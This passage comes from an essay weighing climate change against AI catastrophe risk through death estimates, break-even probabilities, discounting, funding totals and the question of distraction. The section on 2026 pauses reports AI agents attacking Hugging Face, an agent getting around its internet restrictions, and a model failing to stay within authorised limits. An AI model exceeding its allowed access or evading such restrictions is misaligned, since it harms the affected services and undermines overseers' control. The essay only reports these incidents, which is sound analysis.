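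The cost also depends on how economists count deaths. When Bressler added heat deaths to DICE, the damage from one tonne of carbon dioxide rose from $37 to $258, and the best policy in the model changed from allowing 3.5°C of warming to stopping at 2.4°C. Rennert and colleagues' 2022 estimate was $185, including $90 for deaths. The economist David Friedman disputes even the $185 estimate, in a critique that the journal Nature rejected (Friedman (2023), *Critique of “Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2”*).

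### Could climate change end civilisation?

Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge and ten co-authors argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists have neglected the worst outcomes. They pointed out that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change discuss warming of 3°C or more much less than its probability justifies. They wanted research into how hunger, extreme weather, conflict and disease might combine to kill huge numbers of people. In one scenario with high emissions and fast population growth, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today. The countries affected would include two nuclear powers.

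These are *tail risks*, outcomes that are unlikely but far worse than the central forecast. Kemp and his colleagues complained that nobody had done the work needed to estimate the probability of collapse, and they did not estimate it themselves.

Part of the concern is about *tipping points*, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself even if the temperature stops rising. UNEP warns that the danger to ice sheets, frozen ground, ocean currents and coral reefs grows with every fraction of a degree. According to Climate Action Tracker, the Amazon could turn towards savannah at 1.5°C if deforestation continues. Ice sheets take centuries to melt, which gives people time to move inland but leaves their descendants with far higher seas. The most extreme possibility is that low clouds over the subtropical oceans break up. Based on one model, this could add about 8°C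 of warming, but it would take nearly three times the present concentration of carbon dioxide.

John Halstead, who spent years researching climate risk for donors, thinks that even high warming is very unlikely to end civilisation. In *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022), he examined the ways it might do so and found none that seemed large enough. Farm yields have risen much faster than warming is projected to reduce them, so the world should still produce more food per person than today. People already thrive in climates that differ by far more than 3°C. The most likely causes of a war between great powers are a shift in power between them, a dispute over a place such as Taiwan, or a false alarm about a nuclear launch, and a hotter climate has little to do with any of these.

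His critics reply that the models leave out the things that might cause a collapse. A model without wars or mass migration can't show that they are unlikely, and it may predict small losses only because it omits the way one failure sets off another. Averages can also mislead, because farmers might cope with steady warming but not with several failed harvests in a row while supply chains and banks were also in trouble. A severe heatwave in South Asia could ruin crops, drive people across borders and raise tension between India and Pakistan until one of them used nuclear weapons. The smoke from burning cities could then cut harvests around the world.

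Halstead's defenders answer that something has to start the chain of events that leads to collapse. If climate change does about as much direct damage as bad housing policy or wasteful water use, they find it odd to expect climate change to bring down civilisation when those problems haven't.

The critics are right that a small economic loss doesn't prove collapse impossible. But a story about India and Pakistan doesn't establish how likely collapse is, and each added step makes the whole story less likely. People who worry about AI can't easily dismiss the story for lack of a tested model, since nobody has a tested model of extinction by AI either. Climate change, however, lacks a plausible way of killing the *last* people. Even a terrible collapse would leave habitable land, particularly in the far north and south, whereas a hostile superintelligence might deliberately hunt down the survivors.

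### Extinction estimates from the same people

It is better to compare AI and climate change using one person's estimates of both. When the estimates come from different people, the difference between them partly reflects those people's temperaments.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for climate change. He used the same definition for both, and it covers more than extinction. Halstead's best guess for climate change is lower, at around 1 in 100,000.

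The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, might have provided a better comparison, because it had dozens of experts and superforecasters argue with each other. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. But the tournament had no matching question about climate change. Its only upper limit on that risk comes from the forecasts for extinction from all causes together, which were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The more recent AI forecasts, including the institute's 2026 panel and the AI Impacts survey, don't cover climate change either.

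The clearest pair of estimates comes from one man, whose colleagues take AI risk unusually seriously. His ranking could still be right even if his estimates are far off. If he overestimated the risk from AI by a factor of ten and underestimated the risk from climate change by the same factor, the two risks would be equal.

### A break-even calculation

Most of the harm expected from climate change falls short of extinction, so a comparison of extinction risks leaves it out. A comparison of expected deaths includes more of it. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 1% chance that AI kills everyone means 83 million expected deaths, the same as Bressler's total for 4.1°C of warming. Dividing any climate death toll by 8.3 billion gives the *break-even probability*. If the chance that AI kills everyone is higher than that, AI causes more expected deaths than climate change.

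| Climate estimate | Deaths | Break-even chance of extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bressler, 2.4°C | 9 million | 0.11% |
| Between Bressler's figures, 2.7°C | 20 million | 0.24% |
| Bressler, 4.1°C | 83 million | 1% |
| Parncutt, lowest | 300 million | 3.6% |
| Parncutt, central | 1 billion | 12% |
| Parncutt, highest | 3 billion | 36% |

Estimates of AI risk vary at least as much. The 2026 panel considered a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, so its figures give only a minimum number of deaths.

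| AI estimate | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 2026 panel, slow progress: 2% by 2100 | at least 17 million |
| Tournament superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | 32 million |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress: 10% by 2100 | at least 83 million |
| Tournament experts: 3% by 2100 | 249 million |
| Hubinger: more than 10% within ten years | more than 830 million |

If climate change kills 20 million people, AI threatens more people on every row except perhaps the first, where the two are about equal. At 83 million climate deaths, climate change threatens more people than AI does on the superforecasters' estimate. At Parncutt's figure of a billion, climate change is the larger threat on nearly every row, and Hubinger's estimate would put AI ahead only if he meant at least 12%. However, Parncutt's billion deaths are spread over as much as two centuries, while the AI estimates stop at 2100 or earlier.

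Someone who ranks climate change first on expected deaths must therefore believe either that AI has less than about a 1 in 400 chance of killing everyone, or that hunger, disease and war will make warming many times deadlier than heat alone. Neither belief is absurd. LeCun would presumably accept the first and Parncutt the second.

The calculation treats all deaths alike, but heat mostly kills old people, while extinction would kill people of every age. If heat victims lose ten years of life on average and extinction victims lose 40, the break-even probability at 2.7°C falls from 0.24% to 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700. If climate deaths come instead from hunger and malaria, which kill many small children, the break-even probability stays at 0.24% or even rises.

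The ranking may change again when a couple considers only their own child. In low-income countries, warming is projected to cause 107 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people by the end of the century under high emissions, which is a risk of about 0.1% a year. The panel's figure for rapid AI progress is equivalent to about a 0.14% chance each year of a catastrophe that most people might survive. In rich countries, warming lowers the death rate in the same climate projection. A couple in Norway could therefore reasonably fear AI more for their child, and a couple in Niger could fear heat at least as much, even if both couples accept the same forecasts.

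### Future generations

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the largest difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later.

If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 100 million births a year, extinction would prevent a trillion births as well as kill the 8.3 billion people alive now. Counting those births lowers the break-even probability at 2.7°C from 0.24% to about 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. Nobody who takes AI risk at all seriously puts the probability of extinction from AI that low.

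Climate change also looks far worse in this calculation. Ord puts its chance of ending humanity's prospects at 1 in 1,000, which could mean a loss of up to a billion expected lives, 50 times the 20 million deaths from heat and cold. If these future lives count in full, the deaths that climate scientists can measure hardly affect the ranking. It depends mainly on whether Ord's two probabilities are roughly right, and those numbers have the least evidence behind them.

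People who accept the procreation asymmetry will reject the trillion figure. They think extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people it kills, so they count only 8.3 billion deaths. Other people value the continuation of science, art or family lines without thinking that every unborn person counts as a death. They have some reason to rank AI higher, but no obvious number to use.

If humanity survives, people born in 2150 will live with warming that began long before them, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Bressler's totals stop at 2100, so they exclude these people.

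### Discounting deaths that come later

Economists usually give future costs less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death in 2036 counts for about three-quarters as much as a death in 2026, and a death in 2096 for about an eighth as much. Discounting therefore gives AI risk more weight relative to climate change, since Hubinger and others expect the danger from AI within ten years, whereas most deaths from heat would come late in the century.

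Many philosophers think it wrong to value someone's life less just because they will die later. A better reason to discount later deaths is that they might not happen. If AI kills everyone in 2040, nobody will die of heat in 2090, so a 10% chance of early extinction reduces expected climate deaths after that by 10%. Economists' usual discount rates reduce them much more. Bressler avoids the dispute by reporting undiscounted deaths alongside costs in dollars, and recommends that other researchers do the same.

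Expressing the damage in money also requires choosing a value for a year of life. Bressler's central estimate uses four times the average person's yearly spending, which gives damage of $258 per tonne. With the same number of deaths, the figure falls to $135 if a year of life is valued at one year's spending and rises to $789 if it is valued at sixteen.

### Who causes the harm and who suffers it

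Expected deaths don't account for whether the victims helped cause the danger. On Bressler's baseline path, one death results from the lifetime carbon dioxide emissions of 3.5 average Americans or about 146 average Nigerians. The projections for rich and poor countries suggest that many of the victims will live where people emitted very little. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, complained that "those least responsible are suffering first and worst", Daily Sabah reports.

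Some calculations make this worse by valuing lives according to income. In the earlier version of the research on rich and poor countries, the cost of heat deaths was about $38 per tonne when the researchers gave deaths a higher value in rich countries and a lower value among old people. When they gave every death the same value, the cost rose to $149.

Someone in a rich country may therefore owe more to the victims of climate change than a count of deaths would suggest, because people generally have a stronger duty to stop harming others than to protect them from harms they didn't cause. A driver who has knocked down a cyclist can't leave to prevent a larger accident that might happen elsewhere. A similar argument applies to AI, since a few companies in a few countries are imposing a risk on billions of people who had no say. But that is mainly a complaint against the companies and their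 governments, because ordinary people in rich countries emit carbon dioxide but don't train frontier models.

### Strong evidence and weak evidence

Temperature measurements show that the world is warming, and physicists can explain why. Doctors and statisticians have recorded how heat affects death rates in many countries, but no comparable record exists for extinction by AI.

The evidence on climate change is very good for temperatures, weaker for deaths from heat, and weakest for famine, war and collapse. At the low end of Bressler's range, even the direction of the effect on heat deaths is uncertain. Parncutt's estimate of a billion deaths is more like a p(doom) than a temperature record. A fair comparison would set the 20 million deaths that researchers can partly support with data against the speculative part of both dangers.

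Cautious people can disagree about how much weight the speculative part deserves. Suppose one programme would certainly save 20 million people, and another had a 0.38% chance of saving all 8.3 billion. The second saves 32 million on average, but 99.6% of the time it saves nobody. Someone who hates the thought of wasted effort will choose the first, while someone who most wants to avoid the worst possible outcome will choose the second, and both can call their choice cautious.

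People should hold a ranking only as firmly as the evidence allows. New research might double or halve the estimate of heat deaths at 2.7°C of warming. A persuasive argument about AI could change someone's estimate of the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, or back again, and either change would reverse their ranking.

### The case for each ranking

People who rank climate change first can point to harm that is already happening. They can argue that warming will probably kill millions of people, drive tens of millions from their homes and do most of this harm to those who did least to cause it, and that this is reason enough even if civilisation survives. They can add that the death tolls leave out most of the damage, and that forecasts of technological doom have no record of success. This is a strong position for anyone who gives priority to present people, to justice or to harms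 with good evidence behind them. It is weaker if they also claim that climate change is more likely than AI to cause human extinction, since Ord and Halstead, who have both studied the question closely, think climate change is very unlikely to do so.

People who rank AI first usually accept nearly all the climate science. They argue that the worst outcome of AI is so much larger that even a small probability of it is enough, about 1 in 400 on present policies, even with no weight on future generations. Many of the people who build these systems put the chance far higher. The argument would still hold if Hubinger's 10% estimate were ten times too high, but it might fail if the estimate were a hundred times too high, which is possible because it is a gut feeling. A chance of 0.1% would still mean about 8 million expected deaths, but that is fewer than heat and cold would probably cause on present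 policies.

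## Which problem is more urgent, and where does extra effort achieve more?

The choice of which problem to work on depends on how large each one is, how soon the work must happen, and how much one more person or dollar would add. The case for urgency is stronger for AI than for climate change. The case for giving the next charitable dollar to AI is probably stronger too, at least for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% or more, but that advantage is smaller than the usual comparison of budgets suggests.

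### Lasting harm and missed deadlines

Because carbon dioxide lasts so long in the air, the temperature depends mainly on how much people have emitted in total. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives a best estimate of about 0.45°C of warming for every trillion tonnes. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so ten years of delay add nearly 0.2°C. Removing carbon dioxide from the air is possible but expensive.

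Climate work never comes too late to be useful. Avoiding a tonne of CO2 emissions in 2046 prevents about as much eventual warming as avoiding one in 2026, although the earlier cut also spares people twenty years of slightly higher temperatures. If warming passes 1.5°C, stopping it at 1.6°C is still better than at 1.7°C.

AI risk may be different. Suppose that one day a company builds a system that nobody can correct or switch off. Safety research, laws and inspections could help before that day and might be worth nothing after it. If the day is equally likely to fall in any year from 2028 to 2047, and a safety project takes five years, a late start is costly:

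| Project runs | Chance that it finishes in time |
|---|---|
| 2027 to 2031 | 80% |
| 2032 to 2036 | 55% |
| 2037 to 2041 | 30% |

But later projects might be better targeted. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the system itself to study. If a team starting in 2037 knew enough to achieve three times as much, its work would be worth slightly more than the first team's, since 3 × 30% is more than 80%. A deadline therefore favours early work only if people already know enough to do something useful, or if the work needs years of preparation, such as training specialists.

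There may also be no single day on which AI becomes dangerous. The essay *Notes from the other existential risk*, which draws lessons for AI from the climate debate, doubts that anyone will be able to pinpoint one. If the danger grows gradually, late effort keeps some of its value, which makes AI risk more like climate change. Climate change has thresholds, such as the loss of an ice sheet, but further cuts in emissions still help after one is crossed.

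*Governing the unprecedented climate lessons to AI safety* argues that people should act before they cross a threshold, and cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals as proof that this can work. Governments negotiated it within two years. But by then scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, so governments were responding to damage they could see. With AI, they might have to act before anyone has measured comparable damage.

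### If AI arrives first

*Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks*, a preprint for climate researchers, argues that dangers from AI may arrive sooner than many effects of warming. It uses three broad scenarios for AI development to consider whether climate researchers should change how they talk to the public, what they teach graduate students and how closely they work with AI safety researchers. It doesn't recommend the same response for everyone.

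A student who starts a doctorate on sea-level rise in 2027 might finish in 2032. Forecasters on Metaculus have given general AI a roughly even chance of arriving by 2033 and a one-in-four chance of arriving after 2045. If AI kills everyone in 2035, a better forecast of sea levels in 2090 will have helped nobody. If AI arrives early and goes well, it may soon do better research than the student could, though it might not be able to restore an ice sheet that had begun to collapse.

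The argument is weakest if AI comes late, or if governments hold it back. Twenty more years of emissions at the present rate would add more than a third of a degree of warming. If the best people in climate research had left for other fields in the 2020s, there would then be too few experienced researchers when countries most needed to know what to build and where. Someone who accepts the Metaculus dates might reasonably cut their estimate of the value of long-range climate research by half, or even three-quarters, but much of it would still be worth doing.

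Work that brings benefits soon is safer, because a heat-warning system or cleaner air saves lives within a few years whatever happens with AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* similarly favours preparations that hold up in any scenario. AI safety research is at risk if transformative AI arrives late. By 2050, such AI may work so differently from today's models that much of the present research is useless.

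### A formula for comparing problems

People who compare causes often use three factors: *scale*, *tractability* and *neglectedness*. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the framework, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, turned it into a formula. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good that an extra dollar does is the product of:

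- scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

*Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* explains that the formula's middle terms cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. The formula is therefore true by definition, but it is useful because it breaks one very hard question into three that people may find easier to estimate.

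80,000 Hours measures tractability by the share of the remaining problem that people would solve if they doubled the effort. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling the effort might remove 10 to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, but only 1% where it is slow. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as solving a tenth of it for certain. This matters for AI because a safety project may well achieve nothing but has a small chance of preventing a catastrophe.

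Suppose two problems are alike except that one receives 1,000 times as much money as the other. Solving either completely would save 20 million lives, and doubling the effort on either would solve 5% of it. A donor has $1 million.

| | Large field | Small field |
|---|---|---|
| Money it already receives each year | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Increase from the donor's $1 million | 0.001% | 1% |
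| Share of the problem solved | 0.00005% | 0.05% |
| Lives saved | 10 | 10,000 |

The donor saves 1,000 times as many lives in the small field. Donating to the large field would save as many if its problem were ten times as big and a hundred times as tractable.

The example assumes that a 1% increase in funding produces the same progress in both fields, so each dollar achieves less as a field grows. 80,000 Hours thinks this is normal, because people take the best opportunities first. The assumption can fail in a very small field. If the only useful step is a laboratory that costs $500 million, the first $1 million achieves nothing unless other donors join in.

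### How much money does each problem get?

Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* that climate finance passed $2 trillion for the first time in 2024. They count public and private investment that cuts emissions or prepares people for warming. About 95% goes to cutting emissions, and only $64 billion purely to adaptation. Climate Policy Initiative (2026), which published the figures, estimates that the world needs at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035. At present growth rates, spending won't reach even the lowest estimate of what emissions cuts require until well into the 2030s.

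Most of this money isn't charity. Households alone spent more than $330 billion on things such as electric cars, heat pumps and small solar installations, and many expected to save on fuel. Banks and companies invested because they expected a profit.

Charitable giving is far smaller. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to cut emissions in 2024, about 2.1% of the world's philanthropy. Foundations gave about $6 billion of that, according to the Packard Foundation's *In conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*.

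Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. These totals count some grants twice because one funder gives through another, and many of the figures are best guesses. For example, they include an expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. In June the foundation said it was finalising AI grants, but it hadn't published a list of them by 1 November.

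More than half of the 2026 total comes from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. It reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Commitments can cover several years, so the money may reach researchers more slowly than these figures suggest.

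Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, uses a narrower definition and gets a lower total of $220 million for "strict" AI safety funding in 2025. All of these totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and most of what governments spend on testing institutes.

| What is compared | Climate | AI safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All climate finance and strict AI safety giving | $2 trillion (2024) | $0.22 billion (2025) | 9,000 to 1 |
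| All climate finance and expected AI safety giving | $2 trillion (2024) | $1.85 billion (2026) | 1,100 to 1 |
| Philanthropy on both sides | $11.7–18.4 billion (2024) | $1.85 billion (2026) | 6 to 1, up to 10 to 1 |

People who say climate change gets a thousand times as much money as AI safety are comparing car purchases with research grants. The last row is the fairest comparison for a donor. A gift to a group that campaigns for cleaner power stations joins a pool of perhaps $15 billion in similar gifts rather than the $2 trillion, though it may influence how that larger sum is spent. The larger totals are more relevant to a government deciding on its next budget.

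In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important risks from AI, far fewer than work on climate change.

### Does anyone know what to do?

In May 2023, soon after leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton said that AI might be more urgent than climate change, and harder to do anything about. He said people could "just stop burning carbon" to address climate change, but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do." *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) also reports that Hinton called a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic" and wasn't sure there was a solution.

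He was right that people know how to cut most emissions. Abraham and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2024, the cost of electricity fell by about 90% for solar panels and 70% for onshore wind, while battery storage costs fell by 93%. Most new large renewable plants are now cheaper than new fossil-fuel ones. A donor who helped pay for early solar subsidies or campaigns can point to a measurable result, which no AI safety donor can yet do.

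Cutting emissions is harder than "just stop" suggests. Nearly 95% of the money for it goes to energy, transport and buildings. Industry, farming and waste get very little, partly because it is less clear how to profit from cleaning them up. Climate treaties haven't stopped emissions from rising. The growth rates UNEP gives imply that the world now emits about 60% more each year than in 1990.

Political support is also uncertain. International public climate finance fell by 6% in 2024, and by 24% for the least developed countries. Rich countries then cut their total development aid by 23.3% in 2025, the largest one-year fall on record, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026). Many tried to protect the climate portion, however.

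Some people who work on AI risk now think their problem is political as well. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, argues that both fields lack willpower more than technical solutions. She quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Five years earlier he had thought the problem needed brilliant new insights, but he now thinks researchers know of about 40 measures that don't seem very hard and would probably remove most of it.

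His list doesn't settle the matter, since Hubinger says Anthropic still has no plan for superintelligence. Both men may be right if the 40 measures would control systems somewhat more capable than today's but fail against much stronger ones. In that case, political will could provide more time, but someone would still have to make the discovery that Hinton couldn't see in 2023.

*Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) compares the institutions that deal with climate change and AI. Climate change has the IPCC, the Paris Agreement, a long record of measurements and, in some countries, laws that force companies to disclose their climate risks. AI has no binding treaty and no reliable test of whether a very capable system shares its makers' aims. Chatonsky wants an equivalent of the IPCC for AI that would report about every six months. That seems worth trying, but the IPCC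 has existed since 1988, and knowing the science in detail hasn't been enough to bring emissions down.

### What pressure achieved in 2026

The campaign to slow AI down gives some evidence about how much extra effort can achieve. In March 2023, more than 1,100 prominent people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded an AI company the same year.

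At least one AI company did pause in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes how, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Hinton went too far in calling a pause "utterly unrealistic", at least for short pauses by one company.

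But these pauses followed incidents inside the company, and OpenAI chose when to end them. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. Competition makes longer pauses harder. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

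A few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the whole industry to slow down. The Los Angeles Times article *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and other technology leaders agreed. Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and check its models, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's other two steps, an agreed pace for the industry and cooperation between countries, depend on people who haven't yet agreed to anything specific. Ten days after the essay appeared, Anthropic launched a new model.

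Governments have done less. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. A few days earlier, President Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. California lawmakers have called for emergency legislation and criminal penalties for the creators of rogue AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access* (2026).

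Public pressure and frightening incidents can win promises and short pauses within weeks, faster than climate campaigners have usually managed. Nobody has yet won a binding limit on how capable a model may be. It is also hard to say how much any donation contributed, because the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation would have alarmed people anyway.

Donors did make one part of the response possible. When OpenAI wanted outsiders to investigate the attack, it brought in Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Donors had to pay for that expertise before anyone knew what it would be needed for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker on Manifund's list, now offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival AI laboratories.

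### How much more tractable must climate change be?

The most common objection to the formula is that people guess the tractability figure. *Effective Altruism*, an introduction to the framework, admits that exact numbers are usually impossible to get and that very few people try to solve the equation. 80,000 Hours often relies on experts' judgement for tractability, which it calls the hardest of the three factors to assess because it requires predicting the future.

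One answer is to solve for tractability rather than estimate it. The table shows how many times more tractable climate change must be than AI safety for an extra dollar to save as many lives. It uses 20 million deaths from heat and cold, 83 million expected deaths for each 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and the middle of ClimateWorks' range for climate philanthropy.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Counting all climate finance | Counting only philanthropy |
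|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45,000 times | 340 times |
| 1% | 4,500 times | 34 times |
| 0.1% | 450 times | 3.4 times |

Counting only philanthropy, if doubling AI safety giving cut the risk on the 1% row by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%, the extra $1.85 billion would save 830,000 lives on average. To do as well per dollar, an extra $15 billion of climate philanthropy would have to save about 6.8 million people, a third of those who would otherwise die from heat and cold, which is a lot to expect. On the 0.1% row, it would have to prevent only 3.4% of the deaths from heat and cold, and a campaign that brought forward a few large countries' climate policies might do that.

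80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when one problem scores at least 100 times better than the other, and it treats a difference of up to about 30 times as a close call. By that standard, a donor who puts the risk from AI at 1% has a moderate reason to prefer AI safety, and one who puts it at 0.1% has hardly any. If the comparison counted all climate finance, the case for AI safety would look certain for both donors.

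The guess about AI could also be wrong in a worse way, because some safety money may do harm. Zvi warns that people who join the field to help often end up making AI more capable. Climate philanthropy can waste money, but it rarely raises emissions. The table also leaves out future generations and all harms from warming except deaths from heat and cold.

### Is AI safety neglected for a good reason?

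Few people fund defenses against alien invasion, but that doesn't make them a good use of donations. AI safety might receive little money because well-informed people, such as LeCun, have considered the danger and found it unconvincing. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when other people ignore a problem for bad reasons.

Some of the reasons AI risk is neglected are bad ones. A company that spends more on safety pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. People not yet born can't vote or donate, and a disaster that has never happened attracts less attention than a flood on the news. The first two reasons also apply to climate change, which for decades received much less money than scientists thought it needed.

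Estimates of the problem's scale should also account for doubt about the danger. A donor who has already lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction from 10% to 1% in deference to sceptics shouldn't lower it again because the field is small. The small budget is new evidence only if it reflects the judgement of experts the donor hasn't yet taken into account.

### Will it stay neglected?

By Manifund's figures, AI safety giving will more than triple from 2025 to 2026. Other things being equal, an extra dollar now achieves about a third of what it did a year ago. A much larger increase may follow if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if the listings go ahead. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects them to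 create the world's largest charitable organisations.

Much of that money will go to other causes. Anthropic says about a fifth of its shares will serve the public benefit, but it has mentioned responding to job losses as one use for its new fund and hasn't explained how it will govern the fund. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* adds that such a company-owned fund, unlike a foundation, doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year. The Gates Foundation's $1 billion for AI, announced in the week after Coxon resigned, is for education, health care, farming and local languages in poorer communities, not for preventing a catastrophe.

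Chuzeville estimates how much funding would reach AI safety in the strict sense. In the model's central scenario, yearly funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, while the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion that year. By 2032, about $20 billion would have built up unspent. Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and it depends heavily on the future value of private companies. If it were roughly right, climate philanthropy would be only about twice as large as AI safety funding by 2028, and neglectedness would hardly affect a donor's choice between them.

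New money could also come with a conflict of interest. As Stan observes, independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. Some funders have tried to avoid this conflict. The Astralis Foundation takes nothing from the major AI companies or their employees, according to Manifund's bulletin, and Coefficient Giving by default donates its shares in AI businesses to a malaria charity. A donor with no stake in AI may therefore help a watchdog more than the size of the gift suggests.

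People may become scarcer than money in AI safety. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but can't find enough advisers to choose the projects. It expects a new grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year. A recruiter has reason to make the job sound important, but a shortage of advisers would also explain Chuzeville's backlog. If people are scarcer than money, someone who can start or judge a good safety project would add far more than someone who donates another thousand dollars.

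## Must people choose between working on AI and working on climate change?

A government can work on AI risk and climate change at once, but a person usually has to choose one for their career. People arguing about the two problems often don't distinguish these cases, and many start from the claim that attention to AI is already hurting work on climate change.

### The claim that extinction is a distraction

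In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the 2023 public statement on extinction risk, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argue that making extinction by AI a global priority would probably "distract our attention from other more pressing matters outside of AI". Climate change is first on their list of those matters. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and funders have limited money. People also copy one another's choice of what to worry about, so one subject can take over a public debate.

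They compare AI with asteroids. A large asteroid could kill everyone, but a strike is so unlikely that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids and far more on clean energy. They want research on extinction to continue, but at a lower priority than climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

These limits are real, but they don't show that attention to AI comes at the expense of the climate. An editor who makes room for a story about rogue AI may drop one about a new phone. The asteroid comparison also works only if extinction by AI is very unlikely. Richards and colleagues argue that it is, because AI depends on people for chips and electricity, and automating the whole economy would take long enough for people to notice and intervene. Someone who accepts that argument should resent the time politicians spend on extinction. But if the risk is 10%, it would be sensible to move some attention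 from climate change to AI. The dispute about distraction is therefore mostly about how large the risk is.

### What happened when researchers tested it

More often, critics claim that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and disinformation. *Nature*'s editors took this view in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

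Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce this result. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

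The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so they can't show what months of coverage would do or how ministers divide their time. They also weren't about climate change. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other societal issues, but their article doesn't report the answers.

At the end of 2023, a writer who works in AI governance looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. Google searches for critics of present-day AI harms mostly held steady or rose after that spring's news coverage of extinction risk. In a simple statistical model, interest in extinction was associated with fewer searches about copyright and more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. The Ford and MacArthur foundations kept funding such groups, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and privacy as well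 as catastrophic risks. The best evidence for the effect is the British government's AI summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with extinction or related dangers. The writer, whose views were closer to the extinction camp's, called each piece of evidence weak, and none of it concerned climate change directly.

### Is AI pushing the climate out of the news?

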